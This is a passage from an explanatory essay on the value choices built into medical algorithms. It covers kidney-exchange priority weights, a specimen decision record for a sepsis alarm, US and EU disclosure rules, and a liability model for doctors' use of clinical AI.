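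The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which facts about patients should and shouldn't affect priority. Age was the most popular, with 80 people in favour of using it and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next, followed by general health. The researchers gave each of these three facts two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who should get a kidney in each.

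A standard statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each patient i a weight w so that

P(i preferred to j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Software finds the weights that best fit all the choices together. If 63 of 100 people prefer A to B, 72 prefer A to C and 58 prefer B to C, the best weights are 1, 0.57 and 0.40. These predict 64, 71 and 59, which differ slightly from the results because no three weights fit all of them exactly. The table shows the weights from the actual survey.

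| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
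| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The researchers used the weights only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination with the highest total weight among those that reach this number. It never gives up two transplants for one highly ranked patient, because the survey hadn't asked anyone to make that choice.

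The researchers compared this software with the ordinary kind in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of patients overall. The ordinary software treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new software matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When they replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed.

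That last result shows a problem with using the weights this way. By the formula, about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old who rarely drank and has no other illness. But if a tie comes down to these two, the software picks the 30-year-old every time, so the other 40% have no influence. As with averaged ratings of faces, the result doesn't show how much people disagree. A lottery with odds of 60 to 40 would reflect the disagreement better, though some people would find it strange to draw lots when most of the public prefers one of the two.

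Majorities can also have preferences that a health service should refuse to follow. The researchers dropped any fact about patients that more people rejected than accepted, and most participants didn't consider race acceptable. But nine people wanted a patient's criminal record to count and only four said it shouldn't, so it passed that test. The researchers left it out of the survey because they kept only the three most popular facts.

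Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't want a real exchange to use their weights. People spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, about 15 seconds per choice, and nobody told them how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. The researchers would involve patients, donors and hospital staff, and give the people making the judgments access to experts. For example, a jury could spend several days deciding which facts may count before a larger survey estimates the weights.

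### One standard or many?

A kidney exchange needs one rule for everyone in it, because each kidney can go to only one patient. Where patients aren't competing, different places could set different standards. A clinic with few eye specialists might reasonably have its software refer only the more serious cases. Local choice also lets a health service try several standards and compare the results. But it means two people with the same eye condition can get different care because of where they live.

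Local choice may not protect minorities either. Suppose a group, M, makes up 20% of the country but 60% of one region, and its members all want a standard that everyone else opposes. They would lose a national vote. If each region votes separately, they win in that region, but members of M elsewhere still lose, and so does the other 40% of the region.

Patients can sometimes choose for themselves when the consequences fall mainly on them, as with statins. The Australian jury combined a national charter for everyone with a right for each patient to refuse AI. This respects people who distrust the technology, but refusing a model doesn't change its standard, including the label and reference population that the developers used. A member of M who objects to the 3-point gap could ask staff to examine the photograph instead, but that would lower the chance of catching a serious case from 97% to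 90%.

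## How can the choice be opened to inspection?

A patient who accepts the eye software may never learn that its developers tolerated a 3-point gap, and refusing it means giving up more accurate screening. If developers published their standards, patients, doctors and hospital buyers could object before anyone was harmed. An outsider might want to know how a model turns a patient's details into a score, how well it performs for each group, or why its designers chose its aim.

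A developer can fully answer the questions about calculation and performance without explaining the aim. If the makers of the American care-management software had published all their code and a table of errors by race, readers still wouldn't have known why a programme for people with complex needs ranked patients by spending. Similarly, the public calculator proposed for Britain's liver score would show patients how much their age matters, but not why the score counts only five years.

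Even a table of errors depends on value judgements. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, point out that evaluators must decide what to test, how to measure it and what result is good enough. They were writing about systems that generate text and images, but a hospital that compares miss rates by sex but not by language makes the same kind of decision.

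### What the usual documents ask for

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. A card describes the model's intended uses, its data and its results for different groups. It should also explain why the developers chose their performance measures and thresholds, so it records some value choices. But it has no entry for why they chose the label. A complete card for the care-management software could therefore have left out why its developers chose spending.

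TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for research papers on clinical prediction models, goes further. Its items cover researchers' reasons for choosing the outcome, how they set any thresholds, what they did about fairness and whether patients or the public took part. Researchers could satisfy the checklist with one sentence on each. No item covers which other outcomes they rejected, how many false alarms they considered as bad as one miss, or who disagreed. The checklist also applies only to research papers, and a hospital may buy a product that no paper describes.

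Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group developed by the Delphi method and published in 2024, people who compile health datasets should describe who is missing, how they sorted people into groups and where the records may be biased. A description of the sorting would have helped readers of the 1999 kidney study, whose staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria. The recommendations also say that developers who use the data should identify groups at risk of harm and report how their model performs for them. This puts on record which groups the developers thought mattered enough to check, which is a value choice. But a well-described dataset can serve many aims, and the recommendations leave the choice among them to the developer.

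### A specimen record

A record of the missing choices could fit on one page. The table gives an example for a hypothetical alarm that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To prompt a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward within 30 minutes. Not for intensive care or for decisions to stop treatment. |
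| Label | New organ failure in a patient for whom a doctor ordered a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics |
| Rejected labels | Billing codes for sepsis, because coding habits vary. Death in hospital, because the alarm should find people whom treatment can save. Organ failure with signs of infection, whether or not a doctor ordered a culture, because this includes people with no infection. |
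| Threshold | A 4% risk of sepsis within 12 hours, which treats a missed case as 24 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Fairness measure | A miss rate of no more than 25% in any group. False alarm rates may differ. |
| Reference population | The patient's own earlier blood tests or, if there are none, the laboratory's normal range, which comes from local blood donors |
| Who agreed | Nine of the 12 members of the hospital's sepsis committee, on 3 March 2026, before anyone tested the model |
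| Who dissented | Two ward nurses wanted a threshold of 10%, because false alarms take staff away from other patients. A patient member wanted the label that doesn't require a culture, because doctors order fewer cultures for patients who need an interpreter. |
| Next review | 3 March 2027, or as soon as any group's miss rate exceeds 25% |

Each entry gives a critic something specific to dispute. For example, a kidney doctor might object that blood donors are healthier than most people their age, so the alarm could wrongly flag an older patient's long-standing kidney disease as new organ failure.

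The ratio of 24 follows from the formula for treatment thresholds, and it is correct only if patients given a 4% risk develop sepsis about 4% of the time. The committee may never have discussed this ratio. If the members chose 4% because a lower threshold would have set off more alarms than staff could answer, the record should include that reason beside the ratio. Readers could then ask whether the hospital should hire more nurses.

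A written reason may not be the real one. A team could choose a label because it was already in the database and think of a clinical justification later. Writing and dating the entries before the first test, as this committee did, at least prevents the team from choosing whichever fairness measure makes the finished model look best.

### Rerunning the model with another aim

The record doesn't show who gains or loses from the committee's choices. To find out, the developers can retrain the model with the label the patient member preferred. They should keep the inputs, the training method and the number of alarms the same, so that any difference comes from the label. Then they can list the patients whom only one version flags.

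Suppose the hospital tries both versions on 10,000 later patients, 1,000 of whom need an interpreter. The committee's version flags 800 patients at the 4% threshold, so the developers let the other version flag the 800 patients it scores highest. Both versions flag the same 600 patients, and each flags another 200 whom the other doesn't. So 400 patients change category, although the number of alarms stays the same.

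| | Committee's version | Patient member's version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who need an interpreter | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 750 | 700 |
| Cases missed by the committee's label: interpreter needed | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Cases missed by the committee's label: other patients | 54 of 270 | 60 of 270 |
| Cases missed by the patient member's label: interpreter needed | 20 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
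| Cases missed by the patient member's label: other patients | 54 of 272 | 60 of 272 |

The committee's version misses 20% of cases in both groups when measured by its own label, well within the 25% limit. It misses 42% of cases among people who need an interpreter when measured by the patient member's label. An inspector who checked only the fairness measure in the record would have found nothing wrong, because the committee's label doesn't count the patients whom doctors overlooked as cases.

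The rerun doesn't prove the patient member right. The other version misses six more of the patients whom doctors treated for infection, and some of the extra cases it catches may not be infections, since an inflamed pancreas, for instance, can also cause fever and organ failure. Doctors could read the notes of the 400 patients who changed category, rather than 10,000 sets. If most of the newly flagged patients turned out to have had untreated infections, the committee would have a strong reason to change the label.

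The committee can test the nurses' threshold without retraining the model. Suppose 500 of the 800 flagged patients have a risk of 10% or more, and the other 300 have an average risk of 6%. Raising the threshold to 10% would remove the alarms for those 300. About 18 of them would develop sepsis and 282 would not, so staff would avoid roughly 16 false alarms for each extra case they missed. That exchange is worthwhile to someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as a 10% threshold implies, but not to someone who thinks it is 24 times as bad. The nurses and the rest of the committee would still disagree, but they would know how many patients the disagreement affected.

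A developer who wanted a favourable result could compare the model only with weak alternatives, such as billing codes. Letting dissenters choose the alternative would be better. Critics outside the hospital also need someone with access to the patient records to run the comparison.

### The law in late 2026

The United States briefly required fairly detailed disclosure for predictive tools under HTI-1, a rule issued in January 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these tools as technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training or example data.

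Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* says the attributes would help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The attributes covered how developers had tried to make the tool fair, but not which labels they had rejected or how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm.

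In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the attributes, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. California's attorney general objected in a letter that this would be a step backwards for accountability and transparency (California Department of Justice, 2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments also opposed the change. ONC went ahead on 26 October 2026, and both requirements end on 28 December. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria in total. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

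Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, describe a separate American rule on discrimination, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers "patient care decision support tools", including simple equations and flowcharts as well as AI. Health providers that receive federal money may not use these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

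This duty would have covered the old race-based kidney equation, but it fits the care-management software less well because race wasn't an input. Luan and colleagues say it is unsettled how far the general ban on discrimination applies to tools that are less accurate for one group but don't use group membership as an input. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but under an executive order, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. The rule doesn't require anyone to publish a model's aim.

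The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring this. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, notes that the Act classes medical AI as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must document what they designed the system to optimise and their reasons for the main design choices. But these documents are for regulators and the organisations that assess devices, not for patients. The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028.

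The US Food and Drug Administration publicly lists 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices authorised through June 2026. Luan and colleagues note that many entered the market with little or no publicly reported clinical evaluation. A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 692 such devices found that only 3.6% of the public summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. So for most of these devices, an outsider can't check performance by group, let alone why the designers chose a particular aim.

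### Does anyone use the information?

In its proposal, ONC (2025) argued that the source attributes had failed. It said it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC had also found no evidence that the attributes had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. In 2024, it had predicted that greater transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models. It now said such benefits were not being realised.

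ONC is right that nobody had demonstrated a benefit, but it made the proposal less than a year after the attributes became available. The lack of public evidence may only mean that nobody had studied their use. Nonalgorithmic adds that the attributes were mostly for the committees that choose a hospital's software and check its safety, rather than for doctors at the bedside. A committee might need to read them only once before deciding not to buy.

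There is better evidence that tests by outsiders can change products. The manufacturer of the care-management software worked on a new label after researchers showed the effects of the old one. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that Epic, a large maker of record systems, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alarms for 18% of all hospital patients. The following year, Epic overhauled the model and changed its definition of when sepsis begins, though the company may have had other reasons for doing so. The definition is the kind of choice that a specimen record would have shown from the start.

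Journalists and campaigners can also obtain records that companies and governments didn't intend to publish. Nonalgorithmic describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The documents concern a Medicare trial in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. They show that within three months, Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers without announcing it.

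In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software hadn't, or 58%. The suppliers may have meant the software to pass every doubtful request to a person, so these figures don't prove that it was wrong. But the suppliers earn part of their fee from savings on refused care, so patients have good reason to ask how the suppliers chose the approval threshold.

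### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies may reply that their models are trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing code or weights, which a competitor could copy. It is a much weaker objection to publishing the aim, because a company can disclose that its software predicts spending, or that a threshold treats a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm, without revealing how it makes the prediction. A label that took years of expensive work might deserve some protection, but the buyer's committee could still read about it under a confidentiality agreement.

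Publishing a score's details can also help people manipulate it. If a transplant centre knew that admitting patients to hospital would move them up a waiting list, it might admit some who could safely stay at home. The risk comes mainly from revealing the inputs and their weights, because knowing only that a score aims to maximise years of life gives a doctor few ways to exploit it. But secrecy hides mistakes. In Britain, outsiders who recalculated the liver score helped discover how it treated younger patients.

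If a regulator rewards hospitals for reporting a fairness measure, a hospital might manipulate the record by reporting whichever measure its model already meets. A reviewer could guard against this by also asking for the rerun, since the committee's sepsis model passed under its own label but failed under another.

### When liability discourages useful tools

Honest records can also create legal risks. If a patient who needed an interpreter died of sepsis after the alarm failed, the family's lawyer could point out that a committee member had predicted the problem. The committee might then leave dissent out of its next record. Aiersilan notes that doctors may also be liable, both for following an AI's bad advice and for failing to use an accurate AI, and suggests that hospitals formally protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation.

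Luan and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how liability for discrimination might affect doctors and developers. In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right, and can consult an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. The doctor pays a penalty for following wrong advice from the AI about a patient in that group.

A simplified version, which leaves out the cost of using the AI and any payment for using it, shows the effect. Let α be the doctor's confidence in the likelier treatment, ρ the AI's accuracy for the patient's group, b the benefit of the right treatment and ℓ the penalty. The doctor's own choice is worth αb on average, and following the AI is worth ρb − (1 − ρ)ℓ. The doctor therefore consults the AI only if

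α < ρ − (1 − ρ) × ℓ/b

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time for the advantaged group and 75% for the disadvantaged one. With no penalty, the doctor consults it whenever their own confidence is below those figures. Luan and colleagues assume that the doctor's initial belief in either treatment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the doctor consults the AI for 70% of advantaged patients and 50% of disadvantaged ones. If the penalty is 0.4 times the benefit, the limit for disadvantaged patients falls from 75% to 65%, and the doctor consults the AI for only 30% of them. The rule is meant to protect these patients from a less accurate tool, but it also makes the doctor less willing to use the tool when it would help them.

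A larger penalty can reverse this effect, because developers want doctors to use their product. In the full model, the developer eventually invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group or makes the AI equally accurate for both, which removes the penalty. If accuracy in the example became 80% for everyone, the doctor would consult the AI for 60% of each group.

Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups. Improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more, so a developer may meet the requirement by making the AI much worse for the advantaged group and only slightly better for the other. If doctors are also paid for using AI, they may use it when they shouldn't.

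These results come from assumptions rather than observations of real doctors, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in accuracy isn't necessarily unlawful. They also assume that the doctor knows from validation results or experience how accurate the AI is for each group. When the source attributes disappear, more doctors may have to guess how accurate it is, and a nervous doctor might avoid using a tool for patients it would have worked well for.

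Weak enforcement could be a problem too. In the model, a small rise in liability makes doctors use AI less for disadvantaged patients, and only a larger rise gives developers enough reason to improve the tools. If American doctors think a discrimination claim is possible but unlikely, they may become slightly more cautious about using AI for these patients while the tools stay the same.
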